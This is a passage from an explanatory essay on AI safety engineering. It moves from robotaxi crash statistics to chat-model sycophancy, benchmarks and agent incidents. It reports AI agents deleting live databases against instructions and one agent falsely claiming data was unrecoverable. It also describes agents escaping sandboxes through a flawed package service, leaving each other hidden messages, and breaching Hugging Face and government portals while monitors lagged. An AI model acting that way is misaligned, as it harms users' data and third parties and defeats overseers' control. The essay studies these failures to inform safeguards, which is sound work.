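None of this means that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They counted Waymo's crashes using reports that NHTSA requires, and divided the count by the miles the cars had driven without anyone at the wheel up to January 2025. They compared the rates for eleven types of crash with those for human drivers, using crash records for similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places.

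Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes overall that injured somebody, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes that caused an injury were 96 percent less frequent (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent.

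Waymo employees wrote the study and Waymo supplied the mileage, but the crash reports are public, so outsiders can check much of the calculation. A harder problem is that people do not report every minor crash to the police, while Waymo must report nearly all of its own, so researchers have to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. It is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis would reduce injuries on the roads as they are, but it is less helpful to a careful, sober driver deciding whether to take one. The study also provides little evidence about deaths, because American drivers average about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles and would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million.

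A collision with a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows how much depends on the comparison. She ran into the road near her school from behind a stopped vehicle, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6, and that by its own model an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the car struck her with less than a fifth of the energy:

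$$\left(\frac{6}{14}\right)^2 \approx 0.18$$

But the model puts the human in the same situation, whereas a careful human might have been driving more slowly past a school at drop-off time. Blad reports that NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at those hours.

Crash rates also leave out the school-bus violations entirely, because none of the recorded ones involved a collision. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be worse at one particular thing. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers do 1,000 units of harm over some distance, of which 10 come from passing school buses. A fleet does 80 percent less harm of every other kind but ten times as much around school buses:

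$$990 \times 0.2 + 10 \times 10 = 298$$

The fleet does 70 percent less harm in total, and a city that banned it would have more injuries. But harm to children around school buses would rise from 10 units to 100. Parents might reasonably reject that trade-off, or accept the cars only if they stay away from schools at certain hours, as Austin asked.

### Rare cases and general rules

After the crash in Tempe, Uber added crossing the road outside a crosswalk to the goals its software could assign to a pedestrian. It also made the software keep an object's past positions when the object's classification changed. The new goal helps only with jaywalkers, but keeping past positions helps with anything that moves, including a deer or a shopping trolley. Uber simulated the crash again with newer software, and the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.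 The simulation tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether developers can make a self-driving car very safe by fixing rare cases one at a time. Sceptics point out that human drivers can fall back on the rule "do not hit things" without identifying what is in front of them. In their view, a car that kills someone because it misclassified something is the product of immature engineering, and handling more cases will not fix that. They doubt that anybody has made software highly reliable by starting with a buggy version and fixing problems until no more appeared.

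Others reply that the largest technology companies build extremely complex software this way. The sceptics answer that this software is still full of bugs, and that those companies would have gone out of business if even one bug in a hundred had killed somebody.

Much of this turns on how the risk is spread over the rare cases. Suppose a car can fail in a million ways, all equally severe, and the second most common is half as likely as the most common, the third a third as likely, and so on. The share of the risk that disappears when engineers fix the k most common is

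$$\frac{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k}{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

Fixing the 1,000 most likely ways of failing removes about 52 percent of failures. Removing 90 percent takes about 240,000 fixes, even if none of them causes a new problem. If each way of failing were half as likely as the one before it, ten fixes would remove 99.9 percent. Nobody knows which pattern driving follows more closely, though Cruise's estimate suggests that serious cases remain among the rarer ways of failing.

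A middle position is that a product only has to get its failure rate below some threshold, and that fixing individual cases may be enough to do this in some fields. If the threshold for a taxi is the injury rate of human drivers, Waymo appears to be below it. This is only weak evidence that fixing rare cases was enough, because a developer can also use general rules.

A rule such as "do not hit things" resembles an interlock because it blocks a dangerous outcome whatever led to it. Volvo's emergency braking did part of this job in simulation, but it also depended on recognising the woman as a pedestrian. A car that brakes hard for every object will also brake for plastic bags, and another vehicle may hit it from behind. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's test cars had in autonomous mode before Tempe, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. Uber had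 delayed emergency braking because of false alarms. A car that stops whenever its software is unsure can also obstruct traffic, as Waymo's cars did when a power failure put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025.

A rule against hitting things would not have prevented the school-bus violations either, because the cars hit nothing. The law protects children who may be hidden behind the bus, and a car can obey it only if the car or a person advising it recognises the bus and its signals. Developers therefore have to handle school buses as a separate case, and somebody has to keep counting violations after the developers announce a fix.

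## Chat models: safety when any text can be the output

A self-driving car meets endless situations, but it can respond only by steering, braking, accelerating and signalling. A chat model such as ChatGPT receives endless requests and can also give endless answers. It builds each answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it can choose among 100,000 tokens at each step, the number of possible 100-token answers is

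$$100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$$

Most possible outputs are gibberish, but nobody could sort the rest into harmless and harmful ones, because the same words can be either. "Trust yourself, you can do this" is good advice for a nervous pianist, but it might get someone killed if they are like the person in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock.

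OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. It is in ordinary language, so applying it takes judgement, and a proof assistant could not check an answer against it. Even experts disagree about what a good answer is. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated answers to people in distress as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had chosen by coin toss.

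Repairs are also less predictable. AECL fixed the Therac-25's data-entry fault by changing a small, known part of the program. A chat model has no line of code for flattery or medical advice. It calculates every answer from the same billions of numbers, called parameters, and developers change its behaviour through training, which adjusts those numbers. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An adjustment meant for one kind of answer can change any other kind, so N, the new risk from a fix, could appear in any of them.

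### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

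OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that an update had to go through:

- **Automated tests** covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** mostly covered harm that a malicious user might try to do with the model's help. They also included questions about suicide and health.
- **An A/B test** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
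- **Hands-on testing** by experienced staff produced the only warning. Some testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. But its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and the Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. Sycophancy was therefore one of the listed failure modes in the risk formula, but OpenAI had not measured its probability. Uber had been in a similar position in Tempe, where it trained its operators to expect jaywalkers but did not design its software to predict them.

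OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against good test results and happy users. It released the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which OpenAI also uses to judge its A/B tests. If people tend to press thumbs-up when a model agrees with them, training will make the model more agreeable and the A/B test will record the result as an improvement. Like Lean's two proof checkers, the training and the test could be wrong in the same way.

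OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have caused the problem in combination. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks for an opinion of a bad business plan. The main reward signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while signals based on what users like give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the second kind of signal has a share w of the total weight, training favours flattery when

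$$0.5(1-w) + 0.9w \;>\; 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w$$

which is when w is above 0.375. A change that raises w from 0 to 0.2 is harmless, and so is a second change of the same size if engineers test it alone. With both changes, w is 0.4 and the model learns to flatter. OpenAI's real changes were more varied, and included better use of memory and fresher data, so the actual mechanism was probably less tidy. But the example shows that the risk from two changes can be greater than the sum of the risks from each.

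OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also decided that behavioural problems, such as deception, made-up statements or an unsuitable personality, could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published in the week of the withdrawal, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

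### GPT-4o after the withdrawal

Restoring the earlier version reversed the change for the worse, but nobody had shown that the earlier version was free of sycophancy. GPT-4o remained available, with one interruption, until OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). By then 0.1 percent of users chose it each day, which The Decoder estimates could be hundreds of thousands of people. The Decoder also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that some users "really love" the model and that it was causing others harm.

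The parents of a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI on October 27, 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). They allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. She died the day before OpenAI retired the model. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older model, and newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help.

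IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the parents want prescription advice to be off limits. They point out that the Model Spec already doesn't let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text. A limit on medication advice would resemble an interlock, but it would be much harder to build than the one on the Therac-25's turntable because the software would have to recognise such advice in any wording. OpenAI already uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block answers that break its rules, and it acknowledges that they sometimes underestimate how serious an answer is. Depending on how OpenAI defined the limit, the limit might also block a warning that stopping an epilepsy drug suddenly is dangerous.

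Eight American states sued OpenAI separately on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety for harmful products. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make people dependent on them. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises the allegation as marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk. These cases are partly about what a company claims when it calls a chat model safe. Parents are likely to hear an overall claim of safety, even if the company's evidence supports only a relative one.

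### From refusing requests to judging answers

Developers of chat models have mostly treated safety as a matter of refusal. They train a model to recognise a harmful request and decline it, and testers count how often it does. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a different method, called safe completions, which trains the model to be as helpful as possible within safety limits. The model may give a partial or general answer and leave out details that could be dangerous. In simplified form, a refusal rule judges the request x, whereas the new method judges the answer y:

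$$\text{choose the } y \text{ with the highest } \mathrm{help}(y), \text{ subject to } \mathrm{harm}(y) \le L$$

where L is the most harm the developer will accept.

Someone who asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed may want to protect a child or poison a neighbour. A model that screens requests has to infer which, and if it is wrong, it either refuses to help a worried parent or gives a poisoner full instructions. If the model screens its answers instead, it can tell both people which products to keep apart and what to do after an accident, without giving quantities or a method.

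When safety is judged by a model's answers, it also covers sycophancy. A user who asks for an opinion on a reckless plan has not asked for anything forbidden, so a model trained only to refuse forbidden requests will answer, and it does harm if its answer encourages the plan.

The drawback is that "safe" becomes harder to check. A tester can recognise a refusal at a glance, but only an expert can tell whether a partial answer about chemistry left out enough to be safe. Even an expert may not be able to judge from a single answer, since several harmless answers can be harmful in combination.

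### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Suppose a safeguard fails on one message in 1,000, independently each time. The chance of at least one failure in k messages is

$$1 - 0.999^k$$

If a chat model has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on each message, independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 percent in a conversation of 10 messages and 39 percent in one of 500. A test that sends one message at a time would show a 99.9 percent success rate for both.

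The failure rate can rise as a conversation goes on, so the real pattern may be worse than this. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long exchanges. ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that breaks its safeguards. That October, OpenAI reported on a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in longer conversations.

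Deliberate misuse can also be spread across several messages. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites research in which attackers split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests and used each refusal as a hint about what to try next. A tester who saw only one of those messages might have found nothing wrong.

Some warning signs appear across separate chats. A person might reveal an intention to hurt someone in one chat and ask an ordinary-looking question in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy called safety summaries, which are short notes about serious warning signs. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time in later conversations. In tests that spanned several conversations, the summaries and new training together improved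 safe responses by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. The announcement gives no starting rates, so it is hard to tell how many failures remain. If the figures are relative, a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

OpenAI also checked whether the notes made ordinary conversations worse. Answers remained broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference between the two versions. This is some evidence that the fix added little new risk, although users' preferences had misled OpenAI in April 2025.

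In about a year, the focus of OpenAI's safety work moved from single requests to answers, whole conversations and a person's recent history. Kasneci and Kasneci go further. Like Leveson, they treat safety as a property of the whole system, which for a chat model includes its tools, its users and the organisations that rely on it.

### Whether failure modes can be removed one at a time

The risk formula treats failure modes as separate terms, so a fix can delete one and leave the others unchanged. Experiments on trained models suggest that this is often wrong. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further, on code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), the models became broadly misaligned, or inclined to harmful behaviour, even on prompts unrelated to coding. By contrast, adding a security flaw to an ordinary program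 doesn't by itself change what the program writes about medicine.

That experiment made models worse on purpose, but repairs and ordinary updates can also have unintended effects. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) notes that removing a model's knowledge of biology might also damage its knowledge of chemistry, because the two subjects share internal representations. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more likely to follow harmful instructions.

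The side effects are sometimes small, and some tests can miss them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a model before and after it was trained to forget Harry Potter. On two sets of general prompts, there were almost no confirmed differences. On prompts to complete a text about a particular person or thing, the altered model was vaguer and more often wrong. The clearest difference scored 0.644 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

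A repair can also work in one setting and fail in another. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, where a model gets high scores in training by cheating instead of doing the task. Safety training on chat prompts repaired the model's behaviour in chat, but not in agent tasks, where it acts through software tools. A developer who tested the model only in chat would have concluded that the repair had worked.

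Models that nobody trained to misbehave have a similar gap. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each request had versions for plain chat, for a model with tools, and for a model with tools under pressure from the user. The tools could, for example, transfer money, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. The researchers used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because the model had left out a required approval.

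Gupta and colleagues then counted how often a harmful request that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe action in the second version. Qwen3-14B had refused 75 percent of the harmful requests in chat, but took an unsafe action on 52 percent of those it had refused. For the other four models, the figure ranged from 10 to 29 percent. Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but this is weak evidence of good judgement, because it used a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests and did so unsafely every time.

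The chat prompts never mentioned tools and the other versions named specific ones, so some of the gap may come from the wording. The five models were also much weaker than the best ones available in 2026. But the result still undermines the conclusion people are likely to draw from a chat test, that a model that refuses in chat will also refuse in other settings.

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for the cause. At each step of its calculation, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a vector. They averaged these vectors over harmful chat prompts and over harmless ones, and subtracted:

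$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

A rough measure of the model's tendency to refuse is how far a new prompt's vector points in the direction r. In four of the five models, this measure fell when tools were available. In pairs of runs where only one ended in an unsafe action, the measure was lower in the unsafe run 76 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model.

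Raising this measure did not fully repair the behaviour, which suggests that refusal depends on more than this measure. When Gupta and colleagues restored it to its value in chat, between 13 and 90 percent of the unsafe actions disappeared, mostly because the model stopped using the tool at all rather than using it safely. Raising it further removed nearly all unsafe actions, but only at strengths that also stopped legitimate uses of the tools or garbled the model's output. A school assistant adjusted this way to reject forged grade changes might also fail to record genuine grades.

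A simpler remedy was to add safety reminders to the model's standing instructions. Compared with neutral instructions, the reminders cut the rate of unsafe actions after a chat refusal from 25 to 3 percent in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 to 39 percent in Qwen3-14B.

Other experiments show that a repair in chat can carry over to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse in plain text, without any tool-use examples, and then tested them for harmful tool calls. The rate of harmful calls fell by 20 percentage points in one model, 55 in another and 62 in a third. A fourth model also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of legitimate calls fell to 81 percent. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that work with images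 refuse less often when they use tools, and that showing them the original request again before they answer partly restores their refusals.

Developers can therefore sometimes remove one failure mode from a trained model without much effect on the rest, but they can't count on it, so they have to test again on other subjects and in other settings after every change.

### What safety benchmarks measure

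Developers do much of this testing with benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already understood the risks they tested:

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks with fixed prompts, such as insults or familiar tricks for getting round refusals | 170 |
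| Risks that people anticipate but do not fully understand | 33 |
| Problems documented in other research but rarely tested as safety risks | 5 |
| Risks that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

About 1 percent of the benchmarks could therefore turn up a risk that nobody had identified. A fixed set of prompts cannot easily include a failure that its author never imagined. Finding new failures takes a more open-ended method, such as having a language model invent the tests or observing many models as they interact. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks listed the risks they left out, which is more worrying because a reader of the other 138 could easily mistake a good score for a claim of overall safety.

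Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, and that only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A pass rate doesn't show how often a problem will occur in use, because some requests are much more common than others. They suggest multiplying the rate of failed refusals by how common the request is:

$$\text{frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

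Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those about hate. Those rates look similar, but requests about hate were nearly three times as common in a large collection of real chats. By the formula, the model would give about 1 unrefused answer about self-harm in 100,000 messages, and about 7 about hate. (The paper also works out figures for violence and sexual content, but it appears to have swapped the prevalences of the two.)

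This frequency estimates $p_i$ in the risk formula, but the total also depends on the severity, $s_i$. One answer that helps someone hurt themselves could do more harm than seven insults. The sum includes only the categories somebody chose to test. A refusal benchmark run on the GPT-4o update would not have detected its flattery.

### Adding tests after each incident

One reply is that tests of known risks still prevent harm, and that developers can add a test whenever something new goes wrong. Yu and colleagues themselves call benchmarks useful for revealing weaknesses. The GPT-4o case also supports this reply, since OpenAI already knew about sycophancy and a fairly simple test would probably have stopped the release. In 2026, after an autonomous model misbehaved during limited internal use, OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests before restoring it.

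The best evidence for the reply comes from October 2025. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for new models. It wrote guides to good and bad answers with the help of clinicians, retrained GPT-5, and measured the change in three ways. The table shows how much less often the new model gave undesirable answers:

| Subject | OpenAI's automated test | Estimate from real use | Clinicians' ratings |
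|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The first two columns compare the new model with the GPT-5 of August 2025, and the third, which shows the clinicians' ratings, compares it with GPT-4o. OpenAI had already described the August model as better than GPT-4o in these areas, so the clinicians should have seen the largest improvement, but they saw the smallest. One possible reason is that OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have improved more at following the guides than at helping people. Another is that the clinicians judged especially difficult conversations and often disagreed with each other.

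Even by the clinicians' figures, the improvement is large. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 500 million users, that would be 750,000 people a week, so halving the number of bad answers could matter a great deal.

Adding tests after incidents has two weaknesses. First, the incident has to happen, and a chat model can reach hundreds of millions of people before anybody writes the test. A limited release can reduce that number, but OpenAI's A/B test was a limited release and still missed the problem. Second, somebody has to recognise the incident as a failure. This is harder with a chat model than with a car crash, because a person whose bad idea has received warm praise may press the thumbs-up button.

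Tests remain useful after developers fix the problems that prompted them. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and any of them could have brought back an earlier failure. If OpenAI runs its sycophancy tests on every new version, it has a good chance of noticing when a seemingly unrelated change, such as one to memory, makes the model flatter people again.

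## AI agents: safety when the output is an action

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools. A program carries out any commands in the model's output, such as editing a file or opening a web page, and feeds the results back so the model can generate its next command. Bad advice from a chat model does harm only if somebody follows it, but an agent's commands take effect at once, and it may issue hundreds more before anyone reads the first.

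### Forbidden and permitted actions

Security engineers have advised for half a century against the obvious way to make an agent safer, which is to forbid whatever it last did wrong. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on controlling access to shared computers, sets out eight design principles, two of which apply directly to agents. "Fail-safe defaults" means a system should refuse any action that nobody has permitted. "Least privilege" means a program should have only the permissions its job requires, which limits the damage any mistake can do.

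Suppose a small firm wants an agent to sort a folder of 400 receipts by month. An earlier agent deleted some of them, so the firm forbids the delete command. The new agent can still destroy a receipt in several ways:

- It can write something else over the file.
- It can move another file to the same name, which on many systems replaces the original.
- It can empty the file, leaving only its name.
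- It can move the file to a temporary folder that the computer clears every night.

The firm could forbid these as well, but the agent could still write a short program that does any of them. The firm could instead permit the agent only to read the receipts and to save copies in a new folder under names not yet in use. No sequence of these two actions can destroy an original.

Let H be the set of harmful things the agent could do, F the forbidden list and P the permitted list. The harm that remains possible is

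$$H \setminus F \ \text{ with a forbidden list,} \qquad H \cap P \ \text{ with a permitted list}$$

The firm must know everything in H to show that the first set is empty, but it only has to examine P to show that the second is empty. If an update gives the agent a new way to change files, only the first set grows automatically. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a mistake in a permitted list tends to block something legitimate, so somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a forbidden list tends to allow something harmful, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

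A list of permitted actions helps only if each action is narrow. A list that includes "run any program" rules out almost nothing. Actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent allowed to read receipts and send email could send the firm's bank details to a stranger.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been building an app this way for nine days when the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration, though it contained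 real data, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. He assumed an instruction could enforce the freeze and repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings, but Replit had no setting that could impose one. An instruction makes a model less likely to issue a command, but the command still works if the model issues it, just as code that deletes a database still runs in safe Rust.

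When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible but false account of its own behaviour, and this agent was also wrong about the backups. A better-supported explanation is that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and live data, so an agent that was supposed to be testing had permission to delete the real records.

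Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was giving every app separate development and live databases "to prevent this categorically", according to The Stack. Replit also made projects easier to restore, gave the agent access to documentation about backups, and began work on a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making any. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

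Separating the databases is a much stronger fix than adding another warning because it removes the agent's permission to change the live database. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. Data can still be lost in at least two ways. First, if the agent changes the structure of the development database, Replit makes the same changes to the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the protection depends on the user understanding the warning. Second, an app may use a database outside Replit's service, where the restriction may not apply.

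### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it, as its founder recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane). The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

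The database was on Railway, a cloud service. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's version of what happened. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Railway later recovered all the data from its own backups.

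Most of Replit's fixes would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. PocketOS already kept its test environment separate from its live one, and the agent was working in the test environment. The separation failed because the token worked in both. Replit's stricter rule, that its agent cannot modify live data, would have helped only if it had also covered tokens for another company's service. A planning mode would not have helped, because the task involved making changes. Easier restoration could have shortened the outage but not prevented the deletion. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented it, whatever the agent tried to do.

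Railway's dashboard already delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that users could undo it, but deletion commands sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway extended the delay to those commands, and Abdelwahab writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is a relative claim, true of the instant deletion of a storage volume. An agent with the database password could still empty the tables without deleting the volume, just as the agent with the receipts could empty a file without deleting it.

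The founder also blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, he objected that a single command could erase both the data and its backups without confirmation. Preventing this would also protect customers when a person is careless.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In the two deletions, someone had given the agent more access than it needed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained access nobody had meant to give them. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed.

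The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them away from the internet and from each other. OpenAI had tested and validated this arrangement. The sandboxes allowed one connection, to an internal service that supplied software packages, and OpenAI assumed agents could use it only for that purpose. But agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to reach the internet and leave each other messages.

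OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet, but the people who later handled the security response did not realize how significant this was. On July 4, heavy use by agents crashed the package service. OpenAI blocked a known route to greater permissions, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. According to OpenAI's timeline, the rebuild took place on July 8, and the agents were back on the internet with a new message board the same day.

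Over the next five days, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained passwords for other systems. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

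The agents gained no points by this. Most already had the right answer to their task, obtained by cheating. They had read online that the test also checked how they found it, but OpenAI's version did not.

OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused some training. It isolated its sandboxes more strictly and extended a monitoring system that reads the reasoning that models write down as they work. For the most severe alerts, it told staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It also began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

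### The incident of September 20

Less than a month after OpenAI published those measures, another agent reached the internet. Its training task was to identify a person from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried other search engines without success. It then reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network filtering.

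*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that OpenAI's safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second was only partly true. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring detected the contact after about 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות* adds that a mechanism meant to stop the run automatically did not work, so engineers stopped it by hand. Either the alert did not count as one of the most severe, or nobody followed the 30-minute rule for such alerts.

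The known harm was slight this time, but OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way. Its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases. In some, reviewers had taken an agent's failure to find what it was looking for as a sign that it had not got out.

OpenAI responded by limiting the relevant network requests to a short list of permitted destinations and types. It also added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent the same kind of access on its own. It paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and looked for further gaps by attacking the system. It decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised what the agent did.

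Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that the pause was the company's second in three months. OpenAI made resuming conditional on confidence in additional safeguards and gave no date. It also said it expected to have to pause again.

By then OpenAI was also reviewing what its agents had done over the summer. According to Mediafax, an agent looking for figures on public medicine spending had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on June 18 and opened some private files, though no personal data. OpenAI discovered this only on August 11 and told the Australian government on September 10. In the United States, agents had used developers' keys to collect data from the Department of Education, and others had reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The information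 in both American cases was public, but the agents had gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations and expects the review to take months.

### Configuration errors or a search for any route

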